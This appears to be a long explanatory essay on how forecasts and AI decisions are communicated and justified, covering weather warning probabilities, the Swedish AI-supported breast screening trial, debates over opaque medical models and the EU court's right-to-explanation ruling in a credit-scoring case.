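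A forecast range can mislead readers who take its top as a maximum. In 1997, months before a record flood on the Red River in Grand Forks, North Dakota, the National Weather Service published two figures for the height of the river. Residents interpreted the figures in different ways, and most did not realise that the water could rise much higher than either. The flood exceeded the forecasts by several feet, and the city had not prepared for it. Yet according to the National Research Council, the forecast missed by no more than one would expect. If the Weather Service had published its usual error, residents could have seen that they might need higher defences, even without knowing how the river model worked.

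A full set of probabilities is not necessarily better than a range. Eicher and colleagues cite an experiment by Durbach and Stewart in which people overloaded with complete probability distributions made poor decisions, and they chose better when they saw only three representative values.

A warning can also describe impacts, such as flooded homes or blocked roads. *Visual Communication of Probabilistic Information to Enhance Decision Support* (Heggli, Hatchett and colleagues) recommends presenting possible impacts and protective actions alongside the probability. This is sensible, because "30% chance of 100 mm of rain" may mean little to someone who does not know whether 100 mm would flood the road. But "the road may flood" is as vague as "possible" unless it comes with a number. The best balance between probability and impacts may depend on how soon the event is expected. *Which forecast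 errors matter most?* (Sauter and Wapler, 2026) cites research in which people cared most about location and likelihood when an event was more than a day away, and more about severity, impacts and protective action as it approached.

### Whether numbers improve decisions

A probability is useful because people have different thresholds for acting. Suppose a road manager can salt the roads for $1,000, and ice on unsalted roads would cost $10,000. If salting prevents the whole loss, it is worth doing when the chance of ice is above 10%. At a 30% chance of freezing, the average loss without salt is $3,000, so salting is clearly better. If the same forecast gave only the expected low of 1°C, the manager might see no need for salt.

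In 2012, Joslyn and LeClerc studied decisions about road maintenance in icy conditions. Eicher and colleagues report that people in the study made better decisions overall and trusted the forecast more when they received information about uncertainty. Ripberger and colleagues found that in nearly all the relevant studies, people who saw probabilities made better decisions, understood the forecast better or trusted it more than people who saw a single prediction.

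The evidence is good, but it is less broad than the total of 327 studies suggests. Ripberger and colleagues list 15 studies in support of this finding, and Joslyn is an author of at least eight, so the experiments may share similar methods and assumptions. The number of favourable studies also does not show how large the improvement was. Mylne reaches the same conclusion but relies heavily on the review by Ripberger and colleagues, so his agreement adds little evidence.

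The disappointing results from the prototypes that Eicher and colleagues tested are consistent with these findings, because Joslyn and LeClerc gave people information that bore directly on one decision, while the prototypes combined a map, several regions and a table of probabilities. Ripberger and colleagues also stress that forecasts with probabilities need to be simple. Still, nearly 90% of the people in the second survey by Eicher and colleagues preferred forecasts with at least some percentages.

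Numerical probabilities are less useful when people have only seconds to respond. The National Research Council describes a dilemma for tornado and flash flood warnings. Clear, consistent instructions motivate people to act, and information about uncertainty may confuse or delay them. But without that information, people may substitute their own estimate, which could be far too low. For an earthquake alert, the case for leaving the number out is strong because taking cover is only a minor disruption. Evacuating for a hurricane is much more disruptive, and people have time to consider whether a 10% chance is enough to justify it.

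### Whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust

Most of the experiments reviewed by Ripberger and colleagues provide evidence against some forecasters' worry that expressing uncertainty will make people lose confidence in a forecast. People also tend to assume that a forecast is uncertain even when it gives a single figure, so leaving out the probability means they have to guess how uncertain it is.

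Ripberger and colleagues cite evidence that a general disclaimer, such as "nobody can ever know for sure what will happen", can reduce trust. Such a disclaimer applies equally to good and bad forecasts, so it doesn't help the reader decide what to do. A forecaster who gives "a 70% chance of flooding" also admits doubt, but tells the reader how likely they think flooding is.

Overstating a forecast's certainty also exposes the forecaster to blame. After the Grand Forks flood, many people blamed the National Weather Service for getting the forecast wrong. If the forecast had stated its likely error, they might still have been disappointed, but the high water would have been consistent with the forecast.

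### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

Minson and colleagues assumed that people would act on every earthquake alert, and their calculations favoured a low alert threshold. The "cry wolf" objection is that people who have taken cover or evacuated for nothing will stop responding.

The earlier figures show how strong the false alarm effect would need to be to justify a higher alert threshold. For r = 25, sending an alert at a 5% chance of damage saves 68% of the preventable losses, while waiting for a 50% chance saves 26%. If people act on only some of the alerts, chosen at random, the saving falls in proportion. Even if everyone acted on every alert sent at the 50% threshold, the 5% threshold would still save more as long as people acted on more than about 38% of its alerts (26 divided by 68). A modest false alarm effect would therefore not justify sending far fewer alerts, but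 a severe one would. The balance could be quite different for an evacuation, which costs much more than taking cover.

Researchers at the University of Washington tested how false alarms affect people's willingness to take precautions after official weather warnings. According to PreventionWeb, the experiment provided the first evidence that false alarms contribute to noncompliance. The researchers also found that warnings were most effective when they included a probability.

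Giving a probability may help because the forecast isn't necessarily wrong when no storm comes. With five separate forecasts of a 30% chance of a storm, there would be no storm at all about 17% of the time, so a reader who understands the number has little reason to start ignoring the forecasts. If the five warnings had simply said a storm was coming, all of them would look wrong.

Other evidence suggests that people are more forgiving of false alarms than of missed events. Sauter and Wapler asked visitors at two open days of the German weather service to grade incorrect forecasts from 1 (excellent) to 6 (insufficient), and collected 1,424 votes. The average grade was 3.17 when a storm was forecast for the visitor's location but hit somewhere else, and 3.69 when it was forecast for somewhere else but hit the visitor's location. Forecasts that understated a thunderstorm's strength averaged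 4.08, compared with 3.63 for those that overstated it.

The survey used invented stories about leisure plans, and its respondents, who were visiting a weather service, may be unusually interested in forecasts. It also measured approval rather than willingness to respond next time. Google's earthquake survey has the same limitation, since people who called an unnecessary alert helpful might still not take cover after five more unnecessary alerts.

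### When the forecast comes from AI

The Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* reports a survey of more than 6,000 adults. About 80% said they would be confident making weather-related decisions using existing, physics-based forecasts, compared with about 40% for potential AI forecasts. About 78% thought physics-based forecasts were accurate, and about 45% thought AI forecasts would be.

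Part of the gap in confidence between AI and physics-based weather forecasts reflects uncertainty rather than a low opinion of AI. The Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts* reports that about a fifth of respondents did not know how accurate AI forecasts would be, compared with less than 1% for physics-based forecasts. Among those who gave an opinion, about 56% expected AI forecasts to be accurate and about 79% thought physics-based ones were, which is a gap of about 23 percentage points, compared with 33 among all respondents.

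Respondents also had decades of experience with the existing method and almost none with AI models, which the Met Office did not routinely use for its public forecasts. Edward Pope, who led the study, calls their attitude "rational scepticism". Few respondents are likely to have understood the equations behind the existing forecasts, so their greater confidence in them probably comes more from experience than from an explanation. If so, publishing the errors of AI forecasts in a form people can compare with their own experience may increase confidence more than describing how a neural network works.

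*Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments in China, with 599 participants in all. People trusted government warnings more than AI warnings. Trust and intentions to take protective action both increased when the two agreed. When they conflicted, people tended to follow the higher-level warning, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it.

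When two warnings differ, following the higher one is often sensible if protection is cheap and a missed disaster would be terrible. When they agree, people have less reason to place extra trust in them if the government forecaster used the AI model behind the other warning. Agencies that issue both should tell people when one relies on the other.

The experiments also presented AI and government as separate sources, whereas the National Hurricane Center's forecasters use AI models to prepare official forecasts. Neither the British survey nor the Chinese experiments can show how much people would trust official forecasts prepared this way.

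### Stated intentions and actual behaviour

Online surveys can compare two versions of a hurricane message, but they are a poor way to estimate how many people will evacuate. Respondents who imagine a hurricane do not have to pay for a hotel, miss work or leave a pet behind, and they cannot see whether their neighbours are leaving. This limitation applies especially to the Utah students, only 3% of whom had experienced a hurricane.

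Researchers can still learn about some influences on behaviour from studies of hypothetical warnings. Eicher and colleagues describe a review by Huang and others that compared 38 studies of responses to real hurricane warnings with 11 studies of responses to hypothetical ones. The effects were similar for 10 of the 17 factors examined, which supports using experiments to study how people interpret warnings. For the other seven factors, the effects differed or were not clearly similar.

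People may also act differently because of a warning even if it doesn't change what they say they would do. The inland colours on the new hurricane map did not make people in the Florida State University study more likely to say they would protect themselves. But in a real storm, someone who sees for the first time that their county is under a watch might look up the local forecast and then decide to leave.

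Surveys after an event come closer to measuring actual behaviour. After a red warning for extreme heat in June, the Met Office found that 96% of people in the area knew about the warning and that 97% of those said they took action. Together, these figures imply that about 93% of people in the area responded, but people may have overstated what they did, and "action" could include very small steps. Evacuation records or traffic counts would be better evidence for hurricanes, particularly if officials could compare similar areas where residents saw different versions of a warning.

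## Breast screening and the clinical trial as a substitute for explanation

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in south-west Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms (breast X-rays) read either by radiologists using an AI system or by radiologists alone. The AI system had learned from past scans, and nobody could fully explain why it rated a particular scan as suspicious. The researchers could still measure what difference it made by comparing the two groups of women, which were very similar. Hurricane forecasters can't make the same comparison for DeepMind's model because they can't rerun a season without it.

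### How the AI sorted the scans

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each scan because the second finds some cancers that the first misses. This takes a lot of work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. To reduce the work, the trial that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* used a commercial system called Transpara. Its developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. The data included more than 10,000 cancers confirmed by biopsy, some of them marked on older scans where radiologists had overlooked them.

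Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1–9, and two read those that scored 10. On scans that scored 8 or more, it could also mark suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but were told to read the scan before turning on the marks. They made every decision about whether to recall a woman for more tests, and could take a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists.

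In the trial, 7.2% of scans scored 10, so more than nine in ten had only one reader. The system gave an extra flag to the riskiest 655 scans, about 1.2% of the total. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they overruled the flag in most cases. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that they recalled only 38.9% of the women flagged.

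### What the trial found

The first five rows of results below come from Hernström and colleagues. The last two come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), which reports a longer follow-up of the women.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
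| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI recalled 83 more women than those without it, found 76 more cancers and raised seven more false alarms. They also did 44% fewer readings. The false alarm rate was about 1.5% in both groups. The false alarm ratio, which is the share of recalls that were false alarms, was much higher, at about 70% with AI and 74% without, because few of the women screened had cancer. A recalled woman in the AI group therefore had about a 30% chance of having cancer, which is a good reason to go back for more tests.

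Those tests usually reveal a false alarm, but a missed cancer can grow until it causes symptoms or the next screening finds it. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. The researchers wanted to rule out an increase of more than 20% when AI was used with one reader for most scans. There were 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The result narrowly met the researchers' standard, and the apparent reduction could easily be due to chance.

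The rise in the hit rate from 73.8% to 80.5% is statistically significant, but part of it may come from detecting harmless cancers, which count toward the hit rate as much as deadly ones. The rates in the table imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Adding the cancers found at screening gives about 420 known cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Random assignment should have put roughly equal numbers of cancers in the two groups, so most of the extra cancers found with AI would probably not otherwise have been diagnosed before the next screening. Later screening might have found some of them, and others might never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). Chance may also account for part of the difference between the groups.

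Hernström and colleagues give good reasons to think that many of the extra cancers mattered. Fifty-three of the 76 were invasive, and the increase was mainly in small cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, which are more likely to be treated successfully. The AI group did not have more of the low-grade, non-invasive cancers that are most likely to be harmless. But neither paper reports whether fewer women died of breast cancer, and the purpose of screening is to reduce those deaths.

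### What a trial can establish

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the women in one group were already much healthier or had much better radiologists. The radiologists also rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans they would read. The researchers kept women in the AI group when the software failed to analyse their scans, which happened 342 times. The results therefore include the effects of these failures and any effect the scores had on the radiologists' attention.

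A mechanistic account might have shown how a pattern of pixels led to a score of 9.9, but it could not have shown whether radiologists would act on the score, ignore it or stop looking carefully at scans with low scores. Their behaviour may also have changed during the trial. Lång and colleagues found 20% more cancers with AI in a safety analysis of the first 80,000 women, and the figure for the full trial was 29%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to work with the system and come to trust it more, though chance could also explain the difference.

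The trial doesn't show whether the benefit came from the scores, the marks or the second reader for high-risk scans. A radiologist also can't learn from it whether the system is right about the scan in front of her.

The trial's setting also limits how far its findings apply, because all the scans came from one make of machine, 16 radiologists at a single unit read them, and Sweden recalls few women by international standards. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system found more cancers than the first human reader on 115,973 earlier mammograms from five services in England's National Health Service (NHS). When researchers ran the system alongside live screening at 12 NHS sites, the scans differed enough from the earlier test data that the threshold for flagging a scan needed resetting. Hospitals therefore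 need to check good results from another place, or from stored scans, before relying on them.

### The argument from accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should judge opaque models mainly by their tested accuracy. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People expect experts to explain their recommendations because experts in some fields can. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will bear a load, since engineers understand the relevant forces very well.
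2. Medicine knows much less about causes. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.
3. Plausible theories have led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They developed more cancer, and more of them died, than in the comparison group.
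4. Doctors' own judgments are often opaque. A doctor may adjust a treatment for a patient's age or other illnesses without being able to say exactly how she weighed them, and the reasons she gives afterwards may not be the ones that moved her.
5. A less accurate model misses more disease or sends more healthy people for tests. Choosing it because it is easier to explain will therefore harm patients, unless the explanation brings some benefit that makes up for the errors.

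London concludes that where doctors understand causes poorly, careful testing should take priority over explanation. He would also limit each model to the task it was tested on, compare it with standard care in trials that measure outcomes important to patients, and keep checking it after hospitals adopt it.

The comparison with medicines is a strong argument for trials but a weaker one for relying on accuracy alone. An aspirin tablet contains the same chemical in every hospital, whereas a model's output can change with the scanner, the patients or a software update. Drug trials also measure what happens to patients, while an accuracy test only compares a model's outputs with the right answers. London's call for trials largely addresses this second difference. *OASIS +*, a study of a model that predicts deaths in hospital, similarly holds that doctors should adopt a predictive model if a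 randomised trial shows that using it improves patients' outcomes.

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of knowledge. It applies Durán's computational reliabilism to medicine. On this view, a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, quotes the paper's example of a system that recommends chemotherapy doses. A doctor could be justified in trusting a dose because the system is reliable, without knowing how the system produced it.

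Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, found some of these arguments compelling but objected that being justified in believing something is different from being justified in acting on it. For example, a well-tested model might give a woman a 3% chance of having cancer. She and her doctor could have good reason to believe that figure and still disagree about a biopsy, because they differ on how high the risk must be to justify one.

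### Models that scored well and failed

The best-known example against relying on accuracy is a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment made them less likely to die. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues preferred a more readable model in which they could correct the weight given to asthma.

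An accurate prediction could be dangerous to act on. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they go straight to intensive care, but 20% would die without it, and that 10% of other patients die. A model trained on the hospital's records will correctly predict a lower risk for patients with asthma than for the others. If the hospital then uses the model to decide who can safely go home, it will send home people whose risk there is 20%. Testing the model on more of the hospital's records would not reveal the danger, because the patients with asthma in those records also received intensive care.

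London replies that the model correctly predicted who would die under the hospital's usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to predict who would die without that care, which nobody had tested. This is right, but somebody still has to notice the difference. Caruana's team could see the problem from the way the model treated asthma. A trial that sent patients home based on their scores might also have exposed it, but only after patients had died. Being able to inspect a model before a trial is therefore valuable, even if it can't replace the trial.

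A model can also fail because it learned something particular to one hospital. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a 2018 study of a model that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. The model performed very well at first, but much worse on X-rays from other hospitals, which showed that it was unreliable. Examining the model revealed the reason. It had learned to recognise images from a particular machine, which an intensive care unit used mainly for high-risk patients.

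A widely used alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, also performed worse than reported. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the alert on their own hospital's patients. It scored 0.63 and missed about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Epic revised the model in 2022, changed how it defined the start of sepsis and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' data. This was sensible, but a model trained separately at each hospital also needs testing at each one.

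London asks for this kind of testing, so the sepsis case doesn't refute his argument, but it is a reason not to accept a developer's figures as a track record. Hospitals used the alert for years before outsiders published a thorough evaluation. During that time, doctors had no explanation of its warnings and no reliable measure of how often the warnings were right.

### How people use the advice

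Buijsman thinks that people are owed reasons whatever the result, but he accepts, for the sake of argument, that only results matter. He then argues that a model's accuracy doesn't determine those results, because a person usually makes the final decision and may rely on the model's output too little or too much.

He describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people relied too little on AI advice. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, saw the answer of an AI system that was right 86% of the time, and could then change their minds. They got 53.9% right, compared with 55.5% for people who had no AI advice. When participants disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time, although they could have scored 86% by following it every time.

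People also adjust poorly to being told how accurate a model is. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues, participants told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, while those told it was 60% accurate still agreed with it 75% of the time. Seeing how often the model was right made somewhat more difference. Participants then agreed with it about 75% of the time if it had been right in 55% of cases, and 85–90% of the time if it had been right in all of them.

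A study by Dell'Acqua suggests that a better model can lead to worse decisions. He asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters with a system that was 85% accurate did worse than those with one that was 75% accurate, spent less time on each decision and clicked on less of the information. Among those with the better system, the more experienced recruiters did worse, apparently because they were more inclined to think for themselves when the AI was usually right.

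Candelon and colleagues tested 758 business consultants in 2023, some of whom had help from GPT-4. On business problems that required information GPT-4 lacked, consultants who used it gave answers 23% worse than those of consultants working alone. A short training session on using the model widened the gap to 29%, compared with 16% for GPT-4 users without training. Today's far more capable models would probably solve many of the same problems, but people can still rely too heavily on a model if they don't know which tasks it does badly.

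These experiments are good evidence that accuracy alone is a poor guide to results, but weaker evidence about what happens in a hospital. Many tested members of the public on short, low-stakes tasks, and people trusted the system too much in some cases and too little in others, so we can't predict from them which error a radiologist would make with a mammography system. The Swedish trial measured results directly, with professional radiologists and real patients. Buijsman himself says that if people using an opaque system still get better results, there is no objection to it on grounds of outcomes. AI-supported screening meets that condition on detection, false alarms and workload.

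However, the result may not last if the system or its users change. Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the risk scores partly to influence them, hoping that low scores would make them less likely to recall healthy women and high scores would make them less likely to miss cancers. This influence is useful as long as few cancers receive low scores, but it could make radiologists more likely to miss those that do.

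A more accurate version of Transpara could increase this danger. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7, which the trial used, with version 2.1. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the newer one to 93.5%. If these figures held in practice, the share of such cancers that received lower scores, and so were read by only one radiologist, would roughly halve, from 12.9% to 6.5%. Radiologists reading the lower-scoring scans would see even fewer cancers and might pay less attention, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did. The newer version may well be better overall, but its higher accuracy doesn't prove that, so a hospital that adopts it should check interval cancers again.

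### Whether explanations would help

Adding an explanation may not stop people from relying on AI badly. In most experiments that Buijsman cites, people who saw feature attributions or counterfactual explanations along with a model's output made decisions that were little or no better. They also became no better at predicting what the model would do next. Buijsman concludes that these explanations failed to give people any real understanding, so the experiments are weak evidence about what a good explanation could achieve.

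This is a reasonable reading, but it means his case for explanations rests partly on hope for methods that don't yet exist. He does have some direct evidence. In a few studies, explanations designed for a particular task made the AI's answers easier to check, and people relied less on wrong answers. In an experiment by Spatola, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who saw only the answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept relying on it after its answers became less accurate.

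Transpara's marks do something similar. They show the radiologist where to look, though not why the system flagged the area, and she can judge it with her own training. In one case from the trial, the mark surrounded a star-shaped mass that turned out to be a 5 mm cancer. The Swedish results are therefore not evidence that a score alone would have worked as well.

*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2026; first online October 2025) argues that explanations can do harm. Doctors find it hard not to read them as statements about causes. A doctor may trust a prediction too much if the explanation fits what she already believes, or wrongly dismiss a useful model if the explanation conflicts with her medical knowledge. The paper recommends basing trust on careful validation and on studies of how a model affects the decisions doctors and patients make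 together.

The pneumonia model shows both the strength and the limits of this argument. A doctor who read "asthma lowered this patient's risk" could make the dangerous mistake of concluding that asthma protects people. She could also reject the model, although it predicted deaths under usual care very well. But Caruana's team used the same information to identify a serious danger. They were developing the model and had time to investigate, while a doctor treating a patient usually has neither the time nor the data. This suggests that developers and hospital evaluators should examine such explanations closely, and that doctors should see them during treatment only if tests show that they improve decisions.

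Buijsman and the defenders of unexplained models both want evidence about final decisions, and neither side thinks that current explanation methods reliably improve those decisions. They disagree about what hospitals should do in the meantime. The defenders would let doctors use an opaque prediction if studies showed that it helped. Buijsman would prefer to give the AI a different job, so that a person can explain the final decision without referring to the AI.

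One of Buijsman's examples is a newer system for sepsis. It suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish between them, instead of telling doctors whether a patient has the condition. Doctors then make the diagnosis from test results they understand. Another example is a Swedish screening study by Dembrower and colleagues, in which one radiologist and one AI system checked each scan independently, so the AI could not influence the radiologist's reading. By Buijsman's account, a woman went for further tests if either of them found something suspicious. Those tests determined whether she had cancer.

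In the large Swedish trial, the AI was much closer to the decision, since radiologists saw its scores as they read the scans. This is nearer to the arrangement Buijsman warns against, but it worked well. One likely reason is that recalling a woman is only a step towards a diagnosis. A biopsy settles whether she has cancer, and a doctor can explain the result without knowing why the AI gave her scan a 10. Women who get the all-clear don't have this protection, because they don't have a biopsy. For them, the main evidence that the arrangement is safe is the rate of interval cancers.

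### The British trial

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, says the Swedish findings confirm a role for AI-supported reading, while noting that the 12% fall in interval cancers was not significant. The NHS has begun inviting women to a much larger trial, in which a specialist will still look at every scan. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* says the trial should include nearly 700,000 women over three years at 30 sites.

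The new trial will also test how best to combine people and AI. The trial's public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, describes three groups. In the first, two experts read each scan as usual. In the second, the AI checks for cancers after an expert has looked. In the third, the AI analyses the scan first, and the experts see whether it rated cancer as likely. A difference in results between the second and third groups would show hospitals whether it is better for experts to see the AI's result before or after forming their own opinion. Each centre will use one of several approved AI tools, chosen at random, so the findings should depend less on a single product than the Swedish ones do.

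University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells women invited to the trial that tests have found the AI to be as accurate as a human expert at finding cancer in a mammogram. That track record is probably more useful to a woman deciding whether to take part than an account of how a neural network processes an image. A woman who is later recalled will want to know how likely she is to have cancer. If the British trial publishes that figure for each group, recall letters could include it.

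## A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

A woman recalled after a mammogram has further tests, but a customer refused a phone contract because of her credit score gets no second check. Her best hope is to find out why she was refused and dispute the reasons. The Austrian customer refused a €10-a-month contract, known in the court papers as CK, spent years trying to do this. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people in her position a right to an explanation.

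### An explanation that did not match the refusal

The operator had relied on a score from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it had already told her enough. It had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that CK could not understand from this information how the company had arrived at her score.

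That ruling became final, but Dun & Bradstreet gave CK nothing more. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK then went to Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what she should receive. The expert's minimum list was:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
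- the mathematical formula for the score
- the value CK had received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check its account.

The information CK had received, including the score, showed very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had rated her as unable to afford €10 a month, so there was good reason to check that information. Dun & Bradstreet may have used different data or a different calculation for the phone operator, but the judgment does not establish which. Either way, the explanation gave CK nothing to correct because it showed no problem with her credit standing.

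### What the Court decided

The GDPR has no article called "right to explanation", but the Court based this right on Article 15(1)(h), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with their explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Only recital 71, which is part of the law's preamble, adds an explanation to these safeguards.

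Dun & Bradstreet had to provide the explanation, although the phone operator had refused the contract. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had held that producing a score is an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it when deciding about a contract. Without that ruling, each company could have said the other was responsible for explaining, since the operator had not calculated the score and Dun & Bradstreet had not refused the contract.

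The CJEU began with the word "meaningful", whose sense differs between the law's language versions. The Dutch version stresses usefulness, the Romanian relevance and the Spanish importance, while the English and German words can also suggest that the information is easy to understand. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to satisfy all of them (paragraph 41). It covers everything relevant about the procedure and principles by which a computer uses personal data to reach a particular result (paragraph 43).

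In paragraphs 55 and 56, the Court explained that people need the information mainly to express their view of a decision and contest it, which they cannot do properly if they don't understand the reasons for it. In paragraph 57, it concluded that they have "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result in their own case.

Paragraph 58 requires the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Because of the word "actually", a general description of credit scoring would not meet this standard for CK, and neither would a clear account of a calculation that the company had not used for her refusal.

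Under paragraph 59, a company cannot comply just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A customer who received several pages of coefficients would have a complete account of the calculation but might still not know whether her address or her income had counted against her. Under paragraph 61, she must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used.

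Under the same paragraph, companies can't refuse to explain a calculation on the grounds that it is too complex. This is a problem for any company whose own engineers can't say why their model refused a particular person. Such a company can look for a reliable method of explaining the result, switch to a simpler model or have a person make the decision.

In paragraph 62 the Court suggested telling CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The Court did not require companies to give one, and it left the Vienna court to judge whether it would be enough for CK.

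The next three paragraphs deal with the mismatch between the explanation and the refusal. CK's right to check that her data are correct comes from another part of Article 15, which gives people access to the data themselves (paragraph 63). If Dun & Bradstreet never showed her the credit profile it prepared for the operator, she can obtain it under her right of access (paragraph 64). If the results behind the explanation and the refusal really did differ, the company must also explain why (paragraph 65).

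### Trade secrets, and who can check an explanation

The Vienna court had argued that a right to information is useless if the company can supply false information and nobody can tell. It thought only the expert's full list would allow a proper check. The CJEU did not give CK a right to the whole list. Under paragraph 74, a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had excluded access, as a general rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU rejected this in paragraph 75 because a national law cannot decide the outcome of every case in advance.

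This division of work is sensible because a customer can use a short explanation, while an authority with technical staff can use the formula. But CK's experience suggests that authorities may not check the formula on their own initiative. The city council accepted an explanation that conflicted with the refusal, and the conflict came to light only because she kept going to court. Data protection authorities can already demand any information they need for their work, so they could take a sample of refused customers, run the company's model on their data and compare the results with the explanations those customers received.

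The CJEU interprets EU law but does not settle the dispute, so the case returned to Vienna. By then, more than five years had passed since the Federal Administrative Court ruled in CK's favour.

### Two explanations of one score

An invented score makes it easier to see what a counterfactual explanation would tell a customer. Suppose a company awards 10 points for each year at the current address and 2 points for each €1,000 of annual income, and accepts anyone with at least 100 points. An applicant has lived at her address for 2 years and earns €30,000. Her score is

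10 × 2 + 2 × 30 = 80,

so the company refuses her.

She needs 20 more points. With an income of €40,000 she would have had 20 + 80 = 100, and with 4 years at her address she would have had 40 + 60 = 100. A counterfactual explanation would be: "You would have been accepted with an income of €40,000, or after 4 years at your address." An income of €35,000 and 3 years at her address would also have been enough.

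Feature attribution starts from a comparison. Suppose the average applicant has 5 years at the same address and an income of €32,000:

| | Points for address | Points for income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 50 | 64 | 114 |
| This applicant | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Difference | −30 | −4 | −34 |

Earning an extra €10,000 would have got her the contract. But the attribution assigns −30 to her address and −4 to her income, so she would probably conclude that her address was the problem and that earning more would hardly help.

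Both explanations are true. The attribution explains why she scored below the average applicant, and because her income is close to average, it accounts for little of the gap. The counterfactual explanation describes what would have taken her to 100 points, and a higher income would have earned her points even though hers is already near the average. Someone who wants a contract needs the counterfactual explanation, while a researcher who wants to know why recent arrivals in a city do badly may learn more from the attribution.

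The attribution also depends on whom the applicant is compared with. Suppose that applicants who only just passed had an average of 2.5 years at their address and an income of €38,000, which is worth 25 + 76 = 101 points. Compared with them, she loses 5 points for her address and 16 for her income. Income is now the main reason for her low score, although neither she nor the formula has changed. An attribution is therefore hard to interpret unless the company says whom it compared her with.

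Counterfactual explanations usually assume that everything else stays the same, which may not be realistic. If the applicant finds a job that pays €40,000 in another city and moves there, her time at her address falls to zero, her score is 0 + 80 = 80, and the company refuses her again. If she waits two years instead, the company may have changed its formula.

A company can also choose which counterfactuals to mention. The Viennese expert gave sex as an example of the data behind a factor. If a model gave men more points than women, the company could truthfully tell a woman that a higher income would have been enough, without telling her that a man with her income would have passed. Critics object more broadly that counterfactual explanations can increase the state's power over people, but a customer can at least use one to spot a mistake. If the applicant has actually lived at her address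 for 4 years, she can learn from the explanation that the company's record is wrong and that correcting it would change the result.

### Explaining a more complex model

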